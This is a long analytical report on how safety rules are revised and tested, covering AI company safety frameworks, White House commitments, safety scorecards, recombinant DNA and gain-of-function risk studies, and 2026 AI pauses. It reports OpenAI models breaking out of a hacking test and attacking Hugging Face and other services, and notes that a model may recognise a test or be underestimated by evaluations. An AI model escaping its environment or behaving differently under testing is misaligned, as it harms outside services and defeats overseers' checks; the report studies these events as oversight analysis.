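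The 2% figure also overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the changes as independent, although one person may have written the account of a whole revision and left out dozens of them. Comparing weakenings and strengthenings within each revision partly avoids this problem. Weakenings were less visible in seven of the eight revisions. A result at least that lopsided in this direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But several of those revisions contained only two to four strengthenings, and the difference in visibility for Anthropic's version 3.0 was only two percentage points.

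Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling, the gap between formal rules and daily work that Meyer and Rowan described. Vaughan's work suggests another explanation, that people who write change logs describe the changes they had in mind and don't notice the rest. That would explain why so many changes go unreported, but not why weakenings go unreported more often. Given the lenient result, the evidence for decoupling is modest. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, and notes that people who write change logs may simply be more enthusiastic about new features.

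### How reliable the coding is

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, coded the rows first. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 found one error. Claude repeated the coding three times from scratch, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs differed from the existing codes. This review sharply reduced the number of changes coded as silent. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, counting a later round of corrections, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

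Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was at least 0.92 for whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. It was about 0.6 for whether the company had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and both the 64% and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depend on that distinction. The errors seem to have partly cancelled out, since the two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%.

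Zhu was the only human coder. Zhu also wrote the rules, knew the hypothesis and settled the disputes, although most of the corrections made the companies look more open. Errors that all Claude models share would not show up as disagreement, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Zhu's final codes show no obvious favouritism, since they record more weakenings for Anthropic than for any other company. A second human coder would still be a better check than a third Claude model, and Zhu has published the material that person would need.

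Zhu also had no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell whether 64% is high. In 1978 the NIH explained its changes one by one, which suggests that an organisation can do much better. But nobody has calculated the rate for the NIH, or for the privacy policies and industry codes that companies often revise.

### Before and after January 2026

California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, took effect on January 1, 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. The share of weakenings fell from 78% to 72%.

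These figures show at most that no general improvement followed the law in its first months. They don't show that the law made companies less open or their frameworks stricter, partly because the later group includes Meta, Microsoft and Naver, which are not in the earlier one. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in both groups. Anthropic's figure rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Anthropic's later revision was also a complete rewrite, which is harder to summarise.

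### Scores for what the frameworks contain

A company can strengthen a very weak framework and still have a weak one. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the strength of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest standard, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher assessed each criterion first, and others reviewed the assessment.

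Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated a more forgiving benchmark, the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 10% on two criteria and another scored 20% and 60%, their averages would be 45% and 40%, but a company that copied the better provision on each criterion would score 70%. For the real frameworks, this "peer ceiling" is 54%, three times the median.

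The gap was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Companies could immediately copy risk committees and internal auditors from banks, so their absence looks like a choice. In risk analysis even the ceiling was only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. The ceiling doesn't prove that one company could keep all these promises at once. Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers, and a company without very dangerous models can make many promises that require little of it. SaferAI also helped produce one of the stronger frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42.

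Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues lowered several of the companies' scores as a result. xAI, for example, had replaced firm wording with "may" in many places. Zhu coded the same revisions and found 17 changes that weakened each framework, compared with 7 that strengthened Google DeepMind's and 10 that strengthened xAI's. Zhu's findings support those of Stelling and colleagues but are not fully independent, because Zhu used examples from their study to calibrate the coding.

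Progress can also reverse. OpenAI's 2023 framework set up a workstream to look for new categories of risk, but by the time of the study, no framework scored above 10% on looking for unknown risks.

### Did companies keep their White House promises?

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. Their study comes closer to measuring what companies do than the studies of framework texts do.

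Researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original document, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the extra two months probably explain little of the gap. The early signatories may already have been doing more of what they promised. Because the comparison includes only signatories, it can't show how much signing changed what companies did.

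Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score for this area as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because it counts Palantir as 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

A low score is ambiguous here because the companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and secrecy about security can be sensible. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but many companies earned full marks because they made no products that generate either. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful action even if the company did something else that worked against it. They attribute much of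 the difficulty to the promises themselves, which include "protecting children" with no indication of what would be enough.

### Following the same companies over time

*AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Grades convert to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table also includes scores from the institute's July 2025 edition and from *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December.

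| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade for its framework, December 2025 and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+, B− |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+, C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+, C− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+, D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F, F |

The reviewers wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. That is a fair reading of the pause promises, but the leading companies' overall scores have barely changed since December, so they don't show a general decline.

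The framework grades moved in the opposite direction from Zhu's counts. Anthropic's grade rose in the edition that covered version 3.0, although Zhu coded 56 of the 60 changes to its existing commitments as weakenings and one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google DeepMind's grade fell, although Zhu found more strengthenings than weakenings in its revision of April 2026. The experts judged the whole document, including new provisions such as Anthropic's outside reviews, and chose how to weight each part. They also marked Google DeepMind down for its earlier retreat on pausing. Such a grade can capture the importance of changes, which Zhu's count can't, but nobody can trace exactly why the grade changed.

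Small changes in index scores mean little. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then halved, though the company never published a framework. The 2026 edition added two indicators, on incidents and military use, and one reviewer. xAI's fall may be partly real, but this was also the first time the company did not return the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with that policy.

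Other series have similar breaks. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that Meta's rating from SaferAI had risen from 14% to 22% in a year. But SaferAI's 2024 ratings had covered all of a company's public documents, not only its framework, and Meta didn't publish a framework until February 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, scored six companies in all three years from 2023 to 2025. Among these, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, while AI21 and Anthropic rose to the top. OpenAI's first place in the White House study, which used evidence from 2024, may therefore be out of date.

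### Why a text score does not measure conduct

Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in the framework scores, the White House study and the 2026 index. All three also show that outsiders have little power to check the companies. For example, no framework promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and the index's reviewers found almost no independent review of safety tests. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because SaferAI supplied the index's framework indicators and much of the underlying evidence.

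The studies disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, 21% to 20%, because its framework describes threats in more detail and hedges less. The index, which also covers research and testing, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Both rankings can be right, since Meta may have the better framework while Google DeepMind does more research and testing.

A score based on companies' frameworks would favour a company that promises to test every model but tests only half of them over one that promises nothing and tests them all. In a similar case on a smaller scale, xAI's draft framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's abilities and safety. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a framework can earn full marks for having a threshold even if it is set too high for the company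 to identify a dangerous model in time.

A framework's text can also get weaker while the company's conduct stays the same. Now that a company can face fines for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to change "will" to "may", but its staff might go on testing as before. The risk wouldn't have risen yet, though the softer wording would let the company stop testing later without breaking a promise.

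Asking companies directly can fill some of the gap. In response to a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, which nobody could have learned from its framework. But the institute has to take such answers on trust, and four of the nine companies gave no answers. King and Lenox used mandatory emissions reports, but none of these studies had a comparable record of how AI companies test, secure and delay their models.

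## Experiments and tests used to justify changing a rule

Researchers can rarely run an experiment that settles whether a safety rule is too strict. They can't release a virus to find out whether it starts a pandemic, for example, so they test one part of the danger, or a safer substitute for it, and debate the risks they couldn't test.

In a 1981 report, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, described the danger from recombinant DNA as a chain of four events. A hazardous gene gets into a microbe by accident, the microbe escapes, it multiplies and establishes itself somewhere, and it produces something that causes disease. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances of each event, given the ones before it, the chance of harm by this route is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄. The calculation doesn't cover other routes to harm. If each event has a chance of one in 100,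 the chance of harm is one in 100 million. If evidence then shows that the third event is a hundred times less likely, the estimated chance of harm also falls a hundredfold, even if nobody has learned anything about the other three.

### Could K-12 survive in people and make them ill?

The 1977 Falmouth meeting was about the last two events in the chain. Its 45 specialists mostly reviewed existing research on E. coli K-12. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they reached three conclusions:

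- K-12 does not flourish in the human intestine.
- Nobody had shown that the plasmids permitted by the NIH guidelines could spread from K-12 to other E. coli in the gut.
- K-12 did not become harmful even when researchers deliberately gave it genes known to help other bacteria cause disease.

The third conclusion is the most persuasive, because if researchers can't make the bacterium dangerous on purpose, a random piece of foreign DNA is unlikely to do so. The second is weaker because it means only that nobody had seen the plasmids spread.

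The British bacteriologists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith presented experiments at Asilomar in 1975 indicating that *E. coli* K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The Falmouth papers appeared as a journal issue, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*, in May 1978, eight months after the advisory committee published its draft of looser rules.

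The NIH also paid for direct tests. Researchers at Tufts University gave K-12 strains to mice and human volunteers, a team in Texas studied survival in sewage treatment plants, and a naval laboratory simulated accidental spills. Spending on these contracts peaked in 1978 at just over half a million dollars.

The results were more mixed than the Falmouth conclusions suggested. Specially weakened strains survived in volunteers at higher levels than predicted, and bacteria lasted longer than expected in sewage. The studies of plasmid transfer had not included anaerobes, which make up most of the gut's bacteria. These findings damaged the argument for relying on weakened strains as an extra barrier more than they damaged the argument that K-12 is harmless, because a bacterium can survive in the intestine for a few days without settling there or making anyone ill. The experiments did not rule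 out its passing the plasmid to a hardier bacterium in that time.

Newspapers had suggested that escaped bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might colonise people and upset their hormones. A calculation was enough to address this fear. Scientists at a 1980 workshop assumed that the bacteria replaced all the normal E. coli in a person's intestine and devoted 30% of their protein production to the precursor of insulin, and that the body absorbed all of it. Even under these three far-fetched assumptions, the bacteria would add only 0.6 units of insulin a day to the 25 to 30 that a person makes naturally, an increase of 2% to 2.4%. The same method gave a more worrying result for interferon, a protein that affects the immune system. Bacteria making it could release about as much as the maximum daily dose then used in cancer treatment, and nobody knew the long-term effects.

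### The polyoma experiments

The most famous risk experiment tested whether a tumour virus could infect an animal from inside a bacterium. Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, all at the NIH, chose polyoma, a mouse virus so infectious that injecting a few molecules of its DNA can cause tumours. If bacteria could deliver any tumour virus, they should be able to deliver this one. The team put polyoma DNA into K-12, exposed animals to the bacteria in a high-containment laboratory and looked for signs of infection. They published their results in *Science* in 1979.

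The live bacteria caused no tumours. The team inferred that cloning a tumour virus in K-12 was much safer than handling the virus itself, as laboratories already did. But when the researchers injected the recombinant DNA without the bacteria, some of it infected animals, chiefly the molecules that carried two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end.

In a 1979 article in *Nature*, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon said they thought the recent experiments had not assessed all the risks. They found the positive results more worrying than the experimenters did, because a bacterium might give a virus a new way into the body that neither the immune system nor the virus's usual limits would block. They also suggested that some peculiarity of polyoma might make it harmless in this form when other viruses would not be.

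Supporters replied that the risk should be compared with that of the free virus. A workshop on viruses in January 1978 had already concluded that the danger was probably lower when the viral DNA was inside a bacterium. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, there was no evidence that viruses could readily escape from bacteria and cause infection. Someone at a meeting of the NIH's advisory committee suggested testing several other viruses, but it was hard to know when to stop, since any finite list would leave some virus out.

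Rosenberg and Simon were right about the scope of the experiments. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts eleven hazards that scientists were discussing by 1973. One was that bacteria making an animal protein might provoke the immune system into attacking the body's own version of it. No experiment with a tumour virus could address that. The polyoma results justified relaxing the rules for viral DNA in K-12 and made infection from other cloned DNA in K-12 less plausible, but gave little evidence about other bacteria or other kinds of harm. The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar point about the whole programme, which had covered only one genus of bacterium.

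The polyoma experiments were published in March 1979, after the NIH's first big relaxation of its rules, so they could support only later relaxations. They were prominent in the debate over those changes. In December 1979, the virologist Harold Varmus wrote to the NIH's director "in the strongest possible terms" to support looser rules for K-12. Varmus (1979) cited the polyoma work and similar tests by a European group, and called the danger trivial compared with the chemicals, fires and radioisotopes that laboratories already deal with. He also complained that the bureaucracy was now getting in the way of science. Varmus had an obvious interest in the outcome, as did Rowe, who had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines. The European tests therefore matter because they meant the case did not depend only on NIH scientists testing an NIH rule.

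### A faster start for internet connections

Google could test a looser rule for TCP on the real system. TCP is the protocol that splits a web page or file into segments, usually of up to about 1,500 bytes, and resends any that go missing. In October 1986, traffic between two sites a few hundred metres apart in Berkeley, California, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Engineers call this congestion collapse: computers had been sending more than the network could carry, then resending whatever it dropped, which made the congestion worse.

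Van Jacobson proposed that a sender begin with one segment of data and increase the number as the receiver confirms that segments are arriving. In the simplest case, the number doubles every round trip. The IETF adopted this "slow start" and later relaxed it a little. By 2002, a sender could begin with about 4 kilobytes, usually three full segments.

Suppose a web server has to send a ten-segment reply. With a starting window of 3, it needs three round trips, sending three segments, then six, then the last one. A starting window of 10 lets it send all ten in one round trip. If each round trip takes 0.1 seconds, the larger window cuts the user's wait from 0.3 seconds to 0.1, not counting the time needed to open the connection.

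Nandita Dukkipati and colleagues at Google tested the larger window on live traffic and reported the results in *An Argument for Increasing TCP's Initial Congestion Window* (2010). Web replies arrived about 10% faster on average. Connections with long delays gained the most, and users with slow connections also benefited. But the share of data that servers had to resend rose by about half a percentage point, with most of the increase coming from services that opened several connections at once.

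The saving was much smaller than in the ten-segment example because many replies already fit into three segments, and part of the wait does not depend on the window.

Jim Gettys, an engineer who had studied delays in home networks, objected to the larger starting window in a 2011 draft called *IW10 Considered Harmful*, because browsers open many connections in parallel. With six connections, a starting window of 3 segments lets 18 arrive in a burst, and a window of 10 lets 60 arrive. On a home line of one megabit a second, 18 segments take 0.22 seconds to get through and 60 take 0.72 seconds. Data for someone else's voice call in the same house has to wait in the same queue.

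Google's trials could not fully resolve this objection because they measured Google's replies. The voice call uses a separate connection, so a delay to it would not show up as a slower search. The finding about services with several connections fits Gettys's argument fairly well.

The IETF published the larger window as RFC 6928 in April 2013, but only as an experimental standard. RFC 6928 called for further experiments before anyone turned the larger window on by default, and it advised operators who used that window to monitor losses and go back to a smaller one if losses rose. The developers of Linux, which runs much of the web, had already made ten segments the default in 2011.

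This is still one of the clearest examples in the four fields of evidence leading to a rule change. Google had a commercial interest in speed, but it published the drawbacks along with the benefits, other engineers could repeat the measurements, and a server operator who saw trouble could reverse the change in minutes. No general collapse followed, but that is little evidence against the brief delays on individual home lines that worried Gettys.

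### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

Nobody can run a live trial of the rules on gain-of-function research. After the White House paused funding in October 2014, the NIH commissioned a risk and benefit assessment from Gryphon Scientific, which finished it in 2016. The assessment, about a thousand pages long, relied on models of accidents, outbreaks and theft.

Gryphon mostly estimated relative risk, meaning how much more dangerous an accident with a modified virus would be than the same accident with the natural one. It found, for instance, that making the SARS or MERS virus more transmissible would significantly raise the chance that an accident led to a global outbreak. It avoided relying on an absolute figure for the risk because nobody had good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

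Relative risk helps people decide which experiments need the most attention, but it isn't enough to decide whether any of them should go ahead. A modification that makes a pandemic ten times more likely might raise the chance from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and most people would want different rules in the two cases.

Other scientists estimated the absolute risk, and they disagreed widely. In a 2014 paper, Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who favours tighter control, and Thomas Inglesby used past infections in US high-containment laboratories to estimate that the chance of somebody in such a laboratory becoming infected was about 0.2% a year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% a year that a laboratory working on a dangerous, transmissible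 flu virus will start a pandemic.

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the two H5N1 ferret studies, published his own calculation in 2015. He lowered the estimate to account for his laboratory's equipment, its trained and vaccinated staff, and its plans for treating and isolating anyone exposed. He concluded that such work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a rate at least three million times lower than the earlier estimate.

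Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that Fouchier lacked data to justify such large reductions. The final number is even harder to defend, because no safety system has a record long enough to support it.

The CDC's contaminated flu sample of 2014 supports the same conclusion, because neither airtight cabinets nor vaccination prevents that kind of mistake. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure may be too high for the best laboratories, since it comes from an average of many kinds of work.

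In 2016, the government's biosecurity advisers used Gryphon's assessment to conclude that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. That conclusion led to the narrow review that replaced the pause. The assessment gave the government a reason to release many experiments from the pause, but it did not show that the remaining ones were safer than people had feared in 2014.

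### Does an AI model help people plan a biological attack?

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because of an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Experts then graded the plans.

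The internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had been able to rule out that any earlier model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

A good written plan is still far from a working weapon, because laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks relevant to handling viruses, with or without AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

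The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about people with some training or about current models.

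A later lapse at Anthropic showed that a company also has to test whether its safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 the company disclosed that its classifiers had not covered the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. An uplift trial measures what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards, so even a perfect trial would have missed the gap.

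### When models outgrow the tests

Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it became harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic admitted that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Even simple tests can underestimate a model's abilities if the testers don't elicit its best performance. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best answer. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

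A test also stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. If two models both complete all 50 tasks in a test, the result can't show whether one is far more capable. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's second Risk Report, this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research. The company still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

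In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that the company several times concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd that the core assessment leaves out cyberattacks. The first criticism matters more here because the purpose of an uncertain test is unclear if it never changes the rating.

Outside review can partly make up for tests that depend on judgement. The research organisation METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. It published both its review of the original text and an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes, so readers can see what METR thought before the company responded. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ. Outside reviewers can find weak reasoning, but they can't restore the information that a saturated test no longer provides.

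### Which results lowered the estimated risk

| Test | Who ran it | Effect on the estimated risk | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of K-12 | University and government scientists, many paid by the NIH | Lower for K-12 | Looser |
| Polyoma experiments | NIH scientists, with similar tests in Europe | Lower for tumour viruses in K-12 | Looser |
| Larger starting window | Google | Small cost to Google's own traffic; less certain for others | Looser |
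| Gryphon assessment | A firm paid by the NIH | Ranked the experiments but left the absolute risk open | A narrow review replaced the pause |
| Biological uplift trial | Anthropic | Higher, but still uncertain | Stricter safeguards applied |
| AI research tests, 2026 | Anthropic, with METR reviewing one report | Increasingly uncertain | A higher threshold replaced the old one |

Almost everyone who ran these tests had a stake in the result, so having a stake can't by itself separate the good evidence from the bad. Whether others could repeat the work mattered more. Any well-equipped laboratory could obtain E. coli K-12, and any large website could try a larger initial congestion window. Outsiders usually need an AI company's permission to study its newest model with the safeguards removed.

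The E. coli K-12 results have also remained valid because the bacterium has changed little since 1979. An AI company replaces its models every few months, so a reassuring result for one model is only weak evidence about the next.

Anthropic responded to uncertain test results in opposite ways in 2025 and 2026. Its policy in 2025 required it to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. The uplift trial left it unable to do so, and it tightened its safeguards. In 2026 it had similar difficulty with the AI research threshold, and it soon replaced the policy. The tests had become less informative in both cases, but in the second the company also changed what it had to show.

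## What AI companies did when their models neared a danger threshold

A company can follow its safety framework with little sacrifice until one of its models nears a threshold. Keeping its promise may then mean holding back a product. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each built models that worried them, and both companies slowed down.

A framework deserves credit for a delay only if it required the delay and the company would otherwise have gone ahead. Anyone can read the framework to check whether it required the delay, but they can only infer what the company would otherwise have done, mostly from the delay's timing and cost.

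### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the runs resume one by one under tighter controls.

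On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. It announced the finding the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

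OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini reports that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

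OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert about a serious breach is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between runs.

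### Did the framework cause the pause?

The Preparedness Framework called for development to stop at the Critical level until specified safeguards were in place. Both Forlini and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) present the slowdown as required by the framework. That is a good explanation for the restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI announced within a day of its finding.

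It explains the two-week training pause less well. On August 18, OpenAI described the pause in the past tense. If it had ended by then, it began no later than August 4, two days before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and makes clear that it covered more than Astra's training. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the incident seems the more likely reason for the training pause.

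The Critical threshold could not have prevented the incident. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, so the models that broke out were all below it. OpenAI acknowledged needing an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

Whether OpenAI followed the framework exactly is also debatable. It stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements, and it was still putting some of those requirements into practice. It restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1 it formally rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly rated Astra Critical while admitting that its safeguards weren't ready.

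This partly counts in OpenAI's favour, because it took burdensome precautions on a suspicion without waiting for proof. But it also shows how much depends on when a company chooses to make the finding.

### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI published some test results to support its decision. In a test of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might catch some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also built a simulation of the test that had led to the break-in. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

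These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the simulation and decided what result was good enough. Astra may also have recognised the simulation as a test.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, it had weaker safeguards on its own research than on its customers' use of the models. Anthropic had a similar gap, since it left its contractor chats unfiltered.

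OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By mid-November OpenAI had released an updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

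Anthropic had already restricted access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking abilities. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to a timeline by The Next Web.

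Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI stopped part of Astra's development, whereas Anthropic limited who could use Mythos.

Most Anthropic employees gained access to an early version of Mythos Preview in late February, more than three months before the guarded public release, according to a METR chart that Brinton uses in *If it's not safe for the public*. Brinton argues that companies should use only publicly released models for their internal research. But a company can watch its employees more closely than it can watch millions of customers, which is a reason to allow internal use first. Brinton's rule would also give companies an incentive to release models early so that their researchers could use them.

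Anthropic's framework does not seem to have required it to hold Mythos back, because the rules on delay in version 3 concern AI research, not hacking. Anthropic took this precaution only months after dropping its promise to pause.

### The November delay

On November 30, nine months after dropping that promise, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) explains that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, before the company refines its behaviour. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI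 model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a delay in training, and the pause in releases is a separate measure. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists the main steps:

- Anthropic will not start pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by January.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.
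- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research can use it at once.
- It is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. He said no incident had prompted the training delay.

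Amodei's reasons were more general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI capabilities were advancing so fast that efforts to prevent harm needed time to catch up. In the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

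Amodei also hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's precautions, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then take more interest in them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them. He also objects that a company trying to lead on safety by building the most advanced models pushes its competitors to build faster too.

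Anthropic may have been close to one of its own thresholds. METR found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reports. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, a model could count as "highly capable" if the speed of AI progress doubles, though METR may not have measured progress in the way the framework requires. Even if a model had met that threshold, the framework's conditions about competitors might have left Anthropic free to go ahead.

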